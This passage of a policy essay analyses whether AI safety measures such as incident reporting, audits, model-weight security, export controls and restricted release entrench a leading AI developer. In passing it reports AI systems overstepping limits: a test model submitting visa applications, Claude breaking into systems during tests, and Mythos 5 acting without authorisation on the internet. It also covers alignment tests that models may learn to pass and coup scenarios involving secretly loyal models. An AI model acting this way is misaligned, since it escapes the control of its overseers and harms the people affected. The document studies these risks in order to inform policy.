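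A company that searches harder will find more incidents, so a high number of reports could mean a careful company rather than a dangerous one. California has no official count yet, and its first annual summary, due from January 2027, will not name companies. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents, but comparing companies by their number of disclosures would make the most thorough one look the worst.

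Aviation made it less risky for people to report safety problems. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood its clearance to land near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no system for warning other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA created a national reporting system. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, receives the reports, removes names and issues warnings. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty.

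People in aviation have since filed more than two million reports. It is unclear how many lives this has saved. The FAA says the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but it credits new aircraft and regulations as well as a joint safety programme. The 1974 crash is stronger evidence for reporting, because a shared warning could plausibly have prevented it.

The American government is trying a less forgiving approach. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force plans a system for early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but it has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four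 officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A company that expects blame for every report also has a reason to look less carefully for problems.

### Whom the rules bind

A rule that binds only some competitors can change who leads. The current test case is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. The six are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

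1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

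The last three layers are a form of verification, but they help a company's board check its own staff. The auditor's findings go to the board, so rivals don't necessarily learn whether the company kept its promise.

The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists some deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards and aim to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

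The accord probably passes the lead test, mainly because it changes so little. The leading company makes the same promises as the other five, and several of the practices were already in place (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Competitors such as Amazon and every Chinese company gain almost nothing by staying out.

A stricter accord with the same six members would be less neutral. If it delayed each member by three months and the American lead over China is seven months, that lead would shrink to four. The accord would reduce risk only while an American company led, and it would make an American company less likely to lead.

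One solution is to bind everyone who sells in a market. The EU's rules apply to powerful models sold there, wherever the developer is, though they can't force a foreign company to enter the market. An international agreement could reach further. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants one under the name of the "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four goals:

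- People can tell when an AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

All the plausible leaders in the earlier forecast are developing AI in the United States or China, apart from Google DeepMind's work in London. Both countries are in the G20, so the Compact could be far closer to leader-neutral than the accord. But it is only a proposal, with no deadlines for reporting incidents and no way to check what happens in a data centre. Britain's AI Security Institute has promised details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants an international agreement before it introduces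 its own AI law, so British rules may also have to wait for the United States and China.

### Who holds the information

An outside checker needs to know a company's secrets, which a rival could use to catch up. METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is to get the benefit of the check without leaking those secrets.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld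 from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could not check it against what the company was doing. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have no equity in the company they assess.

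The greater access led to more redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on removed evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

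The redactions probably help keep this kind of checking neutral. If METR had published everything, followers could have copied the leader's methods, shortening the lead and perhaps speeding up everyone. But with redactions, the public must take METR's word for its conclusions, and Anthropic decides what counts as a secret. A better arrangement would let a third party, such as a judge or a panel from several countries, rule on disputed redactions.

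METR's checks are also more neutral when they cover several companies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. A check on only one company helps that company understand its own risks better, but gives it no assurance about its rivals.

Governments are more worrying holders of this information. A report that explains how a model escaped its test environment could help an intelligence agency attack a foreign developer, so Chinese and American companies would have good reason not to report to each other's governments. Reports could instead go to a body that, like NASA in aviation, neither competes with the companies nor punishes them. For treaties, Baker and colleagues suggest software that analyses confidential data without exposing it. They also warn that verification could centralise power if the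 devices that detect violations can also switch off a rival's chips, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Nobody has yet set standards for the auditors under the accord. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor might choose a lenient one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The problem is real, though both pieces come from people whose firms sell audits and would benefit from strict entry requirements.

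There is also little agreement on what an auditor should measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for telling whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that the model learned to pass them during training. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but this is much less useful if the tests are weak. Publishing more of the evidence would help researchers build better tests, so Cotra's argument counts against redaction.

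### The cost to small firms

Reports, audits and monitoring have fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A cost of $5 million a year is 10% of revenue for a company earning $50 million but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Applying the same requirement to every company can therefore protect the leader from new competitors.

Thresholds spare small firms most of the burden. SB 53 requires incident reports only from developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The verification methods of Baker and colleagues also exclude anyone who uses fewer than thousands of chips. But thresholds leave gaps. A small company could train a dangerous model with little compute by distillation. A cheat could also spread one large run across many small data centres, so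 Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor fairly small ones. Verification strong enough to stop a determined state would probably burden some small firms.

Governments could pay for the checks instead. Britain is offering AI companies its AI Security Institute's help in evaluating their models, and a small company could in principle benefit as much as a large one.

Small firms also need a say in the rules. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy after the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies to discuss how it would regulate frontier models. The accord could repeat the problem. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety standards. If they base the standards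 on what they already do, only their competitors will have to change. Publishing draft standards and giving smaller developers votes would make that outcome less likely.

### Knowing the gap

Verification might also reveal how far others trail the leader. Race models give conflicting answers on whether this makes a race safer. Much of the gap is already public, because anyone can test a released AI model. Checks would mostly add information about unreleased models and about how much AI is speeding up a company's research, which is roughly what Anthropic asked METR to leave out.

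A check can often be limited to a yes-or-no answer. If the limit on training runs is 5 million chip-hours, rivals learn from a pass that a run was below the limit, but not whether it used 4.9 million or 100,000. If rivals can keep asking, each well-chosen question halves the range, and ten questions would locate the run to within about 5,000 chip-hours. An agreement should therefore fix a few thresholds in advance and not let either side add more. Existing chips may not be secure enough to hide the other details of a run from a state, so early agreements would probably reveal more than the yes-or-no answers.

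Incident reports are harder to reduce to a yes or no, because the details are what make them useful. Removing company names also does little when only a handful of companies could have written the report. It would be better to report the fault without detailing the model's capabilities. All four Claude break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside contractor, and were caused by an internet connection that should not have been there. Another developer using that contractor could have checked its own tests the same day, without knowing how Claude got into anyone's systems.

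## Does strong security for model weights lock in the leader?

Weight security helps safety because a developer can correct a faulty model on its own servers but not a stolen copy. People usually classify it as a measure that locks in the leader, because it stops rivals from catching up by theft. How much it locks in the leader depends on which thieves it keeps out.

### Five levels, five kinds of thief

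*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, provides a widely used scale for the security of model weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
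|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Individual hackers, or skilled groups making low-priority attacks |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Famous hacking gangs, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
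| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A major intelligence agency that wants one company's model above almost anything else |

The experts scored how likely each type of attacker was to succeed with each method. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for capable states, so a company needs defences against them only at SL4 or SL5. At SL3, a company gives few people access to the weights and requires them to use software that resists copying. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

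The cap helps because models are large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, and copying it through a connection limited to 1 megabyte a second would take 23 days. But the cap has to apply to small groups of machines. A million users receiving answers at 20 words a second would receive about 120 megabytes a second in total, and a thief who could hide the weights in that traffic could copy them in less than five hours.

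A company can also drop down the scale without changing its defences, because attackers get better. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The same month, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

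### Where the leading companies stand

RAND assessed OpenAI and Anthropic as at or just below SL3, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times for a story published on 4 December. Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), which is a fair reason to doubt the exact level. But in its August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer does better.

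Earlier estimates were only slightly lower. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (February 2024), Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, put most labs between SL2 and SL3. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. All of these are informed guesses, but together they suggest that the leading companies have gained at most one level in almost three years.

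AI companies are trying to improve their security. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget and perhaps five years of research. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for data centres, appeared only in 2026.

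### Whom a middling level protects against

A company that fully reached SL3 would keep out criminals, terrorists and spies working for other companies, but not capable states. At SL4 it would also keep out the less capable states. In Ladish's example, it might even keep out China if it were number 400 on China's list of targets, but a frontier AI company is probably much nearer the top.

SL4 would therefore leave only a few states able to steal the model, including the leader's most serious rival. It would protect the leading American company against nearly everyone but do little to protect the American lead over China. Strong states can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

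No security level protects a company very well from its own government. RAND notes that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. Moonshot could probably keep its unreleased models from the US government more easily than from the Chinese government. The US government could also obtain an American company's model without stealing it, through the courts or by pressuring the company.

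### How security raises the stakes

Security that did stop a rival state would change the race before anyone won it. Suppose that having the best model alone is worth $W$ to a state, that both having it is worth $S$, and that only the rival having it is worth $L$. Let $q$ be the chance that the loser soon steals the winner's model. The winner expects $(1-q)W + qS$ and the loser expects $(1-q)L + qS$, so the gain from winning instead of losing is

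$$(1-q)(W-L).$$

Suppose $W = 100$, $S = 40$ and $L = 0$. With a 75% chance of theft, winning is worth 55 and losing 30, a difference of 25. If better security cuts that chance to 25%, winning is worth 85 and losing 10, a difference of 75, so each state has three times as much to gain from coming first.

*Hot Take*, a forum post, makes the same point with two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, few would pay to train one. If theft were impossible, the first to reach very powerful AI could dominate everyone else. The post also raises an objection, that investors put $40 billion into OpenAI when states could almost certainly have stolen its models.

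The investors' behaviour makes sense if companies and states are competing for different rewards. A company that stole a rival's model would also need customers and a legal right to sell it, so weak security does little to reduce the commercial reward for leading. A state could use a stolen model for weapons or intelligence without either. Better security therefore probably does little to speed up the race between OpenAI and Anthropic but could speed up the one between the United States and China.

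Strong security could also make a state that is behind more desperate. A state that can't expect to steal the winning model would be hurt more by losing the race, so it has more reason to gamble on an unsafe system or attack the leader's data centres. But a theft just after a breakthrough would leave two states equally capable at the most dangerous moment. Strong security therefore probably increases competitive pressure before the breakthrough and reduces it afterwards.

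(Theft is not a substitute for publication, which in Gan's model slows everyone down. A thief shares nothing in return, and the victim may not know that its lead has gone.)

### The case for protecting the American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for much stronger security in *Situational Awareness* (2024). It concentrates on the period after a breakthrough:

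1. A finished model is a file, so a thief can match years of work and enormous spending by copying it.
2. The worst time to lose the file is when a model can first do AI research by itself. China could then use it to automate its own research, even if it had been far behind.
3. The American lead would disappear, and both countries would race on without time for precautions.
4. Security good enough to prevent this takes years to build and is impossible without government help, so the work has to start long before the model exists.

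Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one to two months leaves none. The current American lead is somewhere in between.

Strict security would slow the leader down, but Aschenbrenner thinks that working at 90% of full speed is better than letting a rival steal everything. A rough calculation supports this. A 10% slowdown means losing 1.2 months of progress a year. If the United States leads by seven months and a theft would erase that lead, the slowdown is worthwhile when it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 17 percentage points. A 50% slowdown loses six months a year, so it would have to lower the chance by at least 86 points.

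Even a 10% slowdown could make a single company lose first place to a domestic competitor. Aschenbrenner and Ladish both call this a tragedy of the commons. A security standard that applied to all American developers would solve it, because complying wouldn't put any of them behind the others. Another RAND report, on how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health industries, finds that such a system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, checks and penalties.

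Aschenbrenner's argument depends on who leads, since it is about keeping the United States ahead of China. If a Chinese company led, the reasoning in steps 2 and 3 would give Americans a motive to steal its model. Like the race models, the argument also assumes that the leader would spend the protected time on safety.

### What security does under any leader

Aschenbrenner also makes an argument that doesn't depend on who leads. Safety measures achieve little if a terrorist or a rogue state can take the model and run it without them. For example, Anthropic's publicly released Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only invited customers can use. The main difference is that Fable has more filters to block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable's weights could run them without the filters and effectively have Mythos.

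Ladish adds that thieves are unlikely to be careful. A developer's plan for using a powerful model safely might depend on constant monitoring and slow deployment, and an actor under enough pressure to steal the model would probably skip both.

The number of thieves matters too. Suppose each actor with a copy of a dangerous model has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Who has the model | Number of actors | Chance of catastrophe |
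|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | 1 | 5% |
| The developer and one rival state | 2 | 10% |
| The developer, several states and many criminal groups | 20 | 64% |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from keeping out the 18 weaker actors, which SL4 would do. Going on to SL5 would remove only the last five percentage points, but it would account for nearly all of the effect on the lead between states. SL4 is therefore much closer to leader-neutral than SL5. (A rival state that was far more reckless than the developer would change this, since it might add much more than five points.)

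Security can also protect a country that has no lead. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once AI does most AI research and the United States and China are nearly level. A setback of a few weeks might then be permanent, and a rival could cause one by quietly corrupting the training data. Either side would benefit from defences against sabotage, even if it had nothing the other wanted to steal.

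### Guarding weights but not ideas

Some people think strong security for model weights is pointless because a determined state will get in anyway, or because the defences would slow research too much. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, concedes that information security is very hard and that companies can't afford every measure on their own, but he thinks they can protect the weights, for three reasons.

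First, model weights are harder to steal than ideas because they are so large. A person could memorise an idea in a minute, but writing down a trillion parameters at one per second would take tens of thousands of years. Data centres can limit the types and amounts of data that leave, and staff can investigate anything outside those limits. Second, few people need access to the file, because customers and most researchers can use a model without being able to copy it. Third, governments and companies can share the cost of developing better defences, as countries with good controls on nuclear weapons have helped others to secure theirs.

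Brundage's examples of successful security are encouraging but imperfect comparisons for model weights. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, and companies routinely protect cryptographic keys that would be worth billions to a thief. But nuclear weapons mostly sit unused, and a key is tiny and does one job, whereas an AI company has to keep its weights running on thousands of chips for millions of customers.

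Brundage expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets, meaning the techniques that make training work better, would cost too much. These secrets could matter more to the lead than the weights. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that stealing these secrets could help China as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge, some as simple as a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Stopping the most capable states could require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work.

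If companies protect their weights but not their ideas, security will entrench the leader less than Aschenbrenner hopes, because a rival state with plenty of chips could use stolen techniques to train its own model and catch up. Guarding the weights would still keep out terrorist groups, which nearly everyone wants to keep out, because they could do little with the techniques alone.

### Security against executives and against the model

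The threats so far come mostly from outside the leading company, but its executives and its own model could also misuse access to the weights. Security against each of these threats affects the company differently.

| Threat | Typical defence | Effect on the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Isolated servers and limits on outgoing data | Protects its advantage |
| The company's executives | No one person can copy or change the model | Limits what they can do with the advantage |
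| The model itself | Containment and monitoring | Makes accidents less likely, with little effect on rivals |

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why executives belong in this table. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and civil servants, and they can refuse. Future AI systems could replace them. The report describes three ways that this could help a small group, or even one person, to take over a country:

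- Governments and armies could replace staff with AI systems that obey only their leader.
- A company's chief executive could give models secret loyalties. Obedient AI researchers would build these into the next generation of models, which would pass them on to later ones, until a government or army deployed them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

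All three require much more capable AI than today's, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher if one project is far ahead of the rest, although a coup would be possible even with several similarly capable companies.

Forethought recommends information security that is "robust against senior executives". Without it, a chief executive could order staff to make a copy of the model with its refusals removed, or change its training in secret. Requiring several people to approve any access would help protect the weights from both outsiders and executives. But it would constrain a chief executive only if the approvers could say no without losing their jobs, so at least one of them should probably work for someone else.

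Security against executives partly answers the bad principal problem because it doesn't rely on the leader to train its model to refuse. It lowers the risk under every possible leader and leaves the lead about the same, so it is more clearly leader-neutral than any other form of weight security. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but thinks one person could not remove some of them, such as government oversight. It also thinks executives have reason to accept safeguards now because none can be sure that a rival won't attempt a coup.

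Stronger security against outsiders can make a coup easier. Forethought expects that executives or officials might cite security as a reason to keep the best models to themselves. Dividing up a project's secrets also leaves fewer people who know enough to raise an alarm. Aschenbrenner and Thiergart consider government help necessary for the highest level of security, but that help would move some control over the leading model from a company to the state, and a head of state might be better placed than a chief executive to stage a coup.

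Security against the model treats it as an untrustworthy employee. Thiergart thinks developers can't contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but containment can give them time to find a better solution. Models have already acted beyond their instructions when they had access to outside systems. Besides the break-ins that Anthropic reported, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. These cases show a need for better containment, but no model copied out its own weights in any of them.

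### Distillation

A rival can learn a lot from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, collects its answers and trains its own model on them.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Two days later, Anthropic published a threat report accusing Moonshot, DeepSeek and other labs of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, and that Google later found similar attempts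 on Gemini.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap with China has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral. Brundage argued that even if DeepSeek had distilled from OpenAI's best models, its R1 still trailed them on various benchmarks.

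Companies can't easily stop distillation without making their products worse. RAND suggests limiting how many answers each account can request, but a rival could spread its requests over many accounts. A million answers of 1,500 words each would come to about 2 billion tokens, the word fragments that developers charge for, and would cost $20,000 at $10 per million tokens. If each account could request 1,000 answers a day, the rival could collect them all in a day with 1,000 accounts, unless the developer noticed that the accounts belonged together.

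Unlike theft, distillation works only on models that the rival can use. Followers can therefore stay fairly close behind a leader that sells its best model, but the leader can pull further ahead by keeping the model to itself. If companies can't prevent distillation in any other way, they will have more reason to restrict who gets access.

### Published weights

RAND leaves models with published weights out of its scheme because there is no value in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November, is one such model. China has embraced open-weight models, and researchers say this is narrowing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

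This also weakens the neutral case for security. Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so a criminal group that can't steal a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can probably download a comparable one within about half a year. Better security at closed companies doesn't lengthen that wait, unless open-weight developers have been relying on stolen models or techniques.

Half a year can still be useful if defenders spend it fixing the flaws the model can find. Developers may also stop publishing weights once their models are dangerous enough, in which case access would again depend on security. But if a company like Moonshot took the lead and kept publishing, weight security would not protect its lead, and its competitors could run the best model a few hours after its release.

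### Restricted release

Companies can also protect a model by choosing who may use it. Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected partners instead of the public. Through Project Glasswing, companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase could use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

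The head start for defenders helps protect the public whoever leads. But restricted release also lets a private company decide which organisations can protect themselves, and a bank in Brazil or a power company in Kenya might wait months for the same access. Governments have also become involved in these decisions. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* reports that the two companies restricted new models during a cybersecurity review, in OpenAI's case at the administration's request. Customers then depend on the goodwill of both the leading company and the leading state.

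Some models have no outside users. In August, Anthropic's risk report described a more capable system, "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. That is a normal way to do research, but if an unreleased model is far better than anything others can use, it creates the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

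Forethought's remedy is to share capabilities with several independent parties, and to share information about what the models can do and how the company uses its computing power. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan similarly opposes limiting frontier cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations, and lists local governments and software providers among the defenders who need them. OpenAI sells access to models, so wider access would also benefit its business. An analyst quoted by Soni and Singh (2026) thinks American safeguards are creating an opening for competitors, and recommends "controlled capability allocation" instead of one set of refusals for everyone.

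Wider access does create more ways in. If each partner had a 2% yearly chance of letting an unauthorised person use the model, the chance of at least one breach would be 22% with 12 partners and 64% with 50. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day that Project Glasswing began, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors who exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. (Both accounts may concern the same incident.)

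Anthropic contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights. A company can cancel an access key but can't recall stolen weights, so it can secure the weights strictly while giving broad access to the model. Courts, legislators, auditors and competing companies could use the leader's best system to check its claims and defend themselves without having a copy. The leader would keep most of its lead in building AI, though some would leak through distillation. It would lose the advantage of being the only one able to use its best system.

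## Do chip export controls lock in a leader, and which one?

Strong security keeps a rival from copying a finished model, while chip export controls make it harder for the rival to train its own. The US government restricts China's access to the machines that make advanced chips, to the chips themselves and, since November 2026, to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### From chipmaking tools to rented chips

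According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the first Trump administration began restricting exports of chipmaking machines to China, and the Biden administration expanded the restrictions. These restrictions have probably kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from moving beyond the 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. American rules also stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced AI chips from foreign factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan.

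The restrictions on finished chips date from October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) in effect banned sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. In December 2025, President Trump loosened the ban by allowing Nvidia to sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, limits a chip's sales to China to half of its sales to customers in the United States.

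For years, Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. For example, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, put servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

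The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November to close this gap. It applies to companies whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Its main provisions are:

- A seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide such a company with a "significant volume" of computing power. Officials decide each case separately.
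- A data centre that starts providing this service later also needs a licence. One that already provides it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.
- Sellers need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the sale.
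- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media, are exempt.

The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of computing speed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. The largest data centre of late 2025 held the equivalent of about 275,000. Linked data centres count as one, but a Chinese company could still rent just under the limit from several unconnected ones. That would be useful for experiments or for serving customers, but not for a frontier training run.

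### Which leader the controls favour

Whether a company needs a licence to rent these chips depends on where it has its headquarters, not on how capable its models are or on its safety practices. OpenAI, Anthropic and a ten-person American start-up can all rent them without a licence, so the controls favour American developers as a group but don't distinguish among them.

If Moonshot took the lead, the same export controls would slow it down and help its American rivals catch up, so they are leader-specific. Whether that would improve the outcome depends on whether the world would be better off with a slower Chinese leader.

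On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own limits on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source releases. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

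The American rule limits remote use of chips, while the Chinese draft would restrict models but still allow remote use of them. The November rule also formally removed a Biden-era export category for model weights, a month after China proposed its controls. China's draft would probably matter most if a Chinese company led, because Beijing could then keep the best model's weights at home. Neither country's controls would protect a leader in the other country.

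### Anthropic's case for a longer American lead

The strongest recent case for tighter controls is Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026). Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. It thinks Chinese labs have the talent, data and energy to compete but lack computing power, and have stayed close through smuggled and rented chips and distillation. If the United States and its allies cut off these routes, Anthropic says, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

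Anthropic expects the lead to reinforce itself, because more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms. AI that helps build its successors would speed this up. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, China doesn't match a major new American model until 2029 or 2030. In its bad one, Chinese models are only months behind, and China adopts them across its economy and army faster than the United States does.

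The company gives three reasons for wanting the longer lead:

1. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Anthropic wants democracies to set the rules first.
2. A close race would push companies in both countries to release models with less testing, and governments would be reluctant to regulate.
3. The United States would have more influence over AI safety in China if it were far ahead.

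Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese developers take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

The first reason concerns the leader's values, so it supports a policy that depends on who leads. The second should apply to any leader, but a longer lead over China would do little about the close race between Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper leaves out this race because it treats "America" as one competitor. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but doesn't make the argument wrong.

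### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding first objects to the timeline. Anthropic's chief executive predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper said 2028. Ding jokes that the technology is always two years away. That objection looks worse now, because AI capabilities have improved very quickly in 2026.

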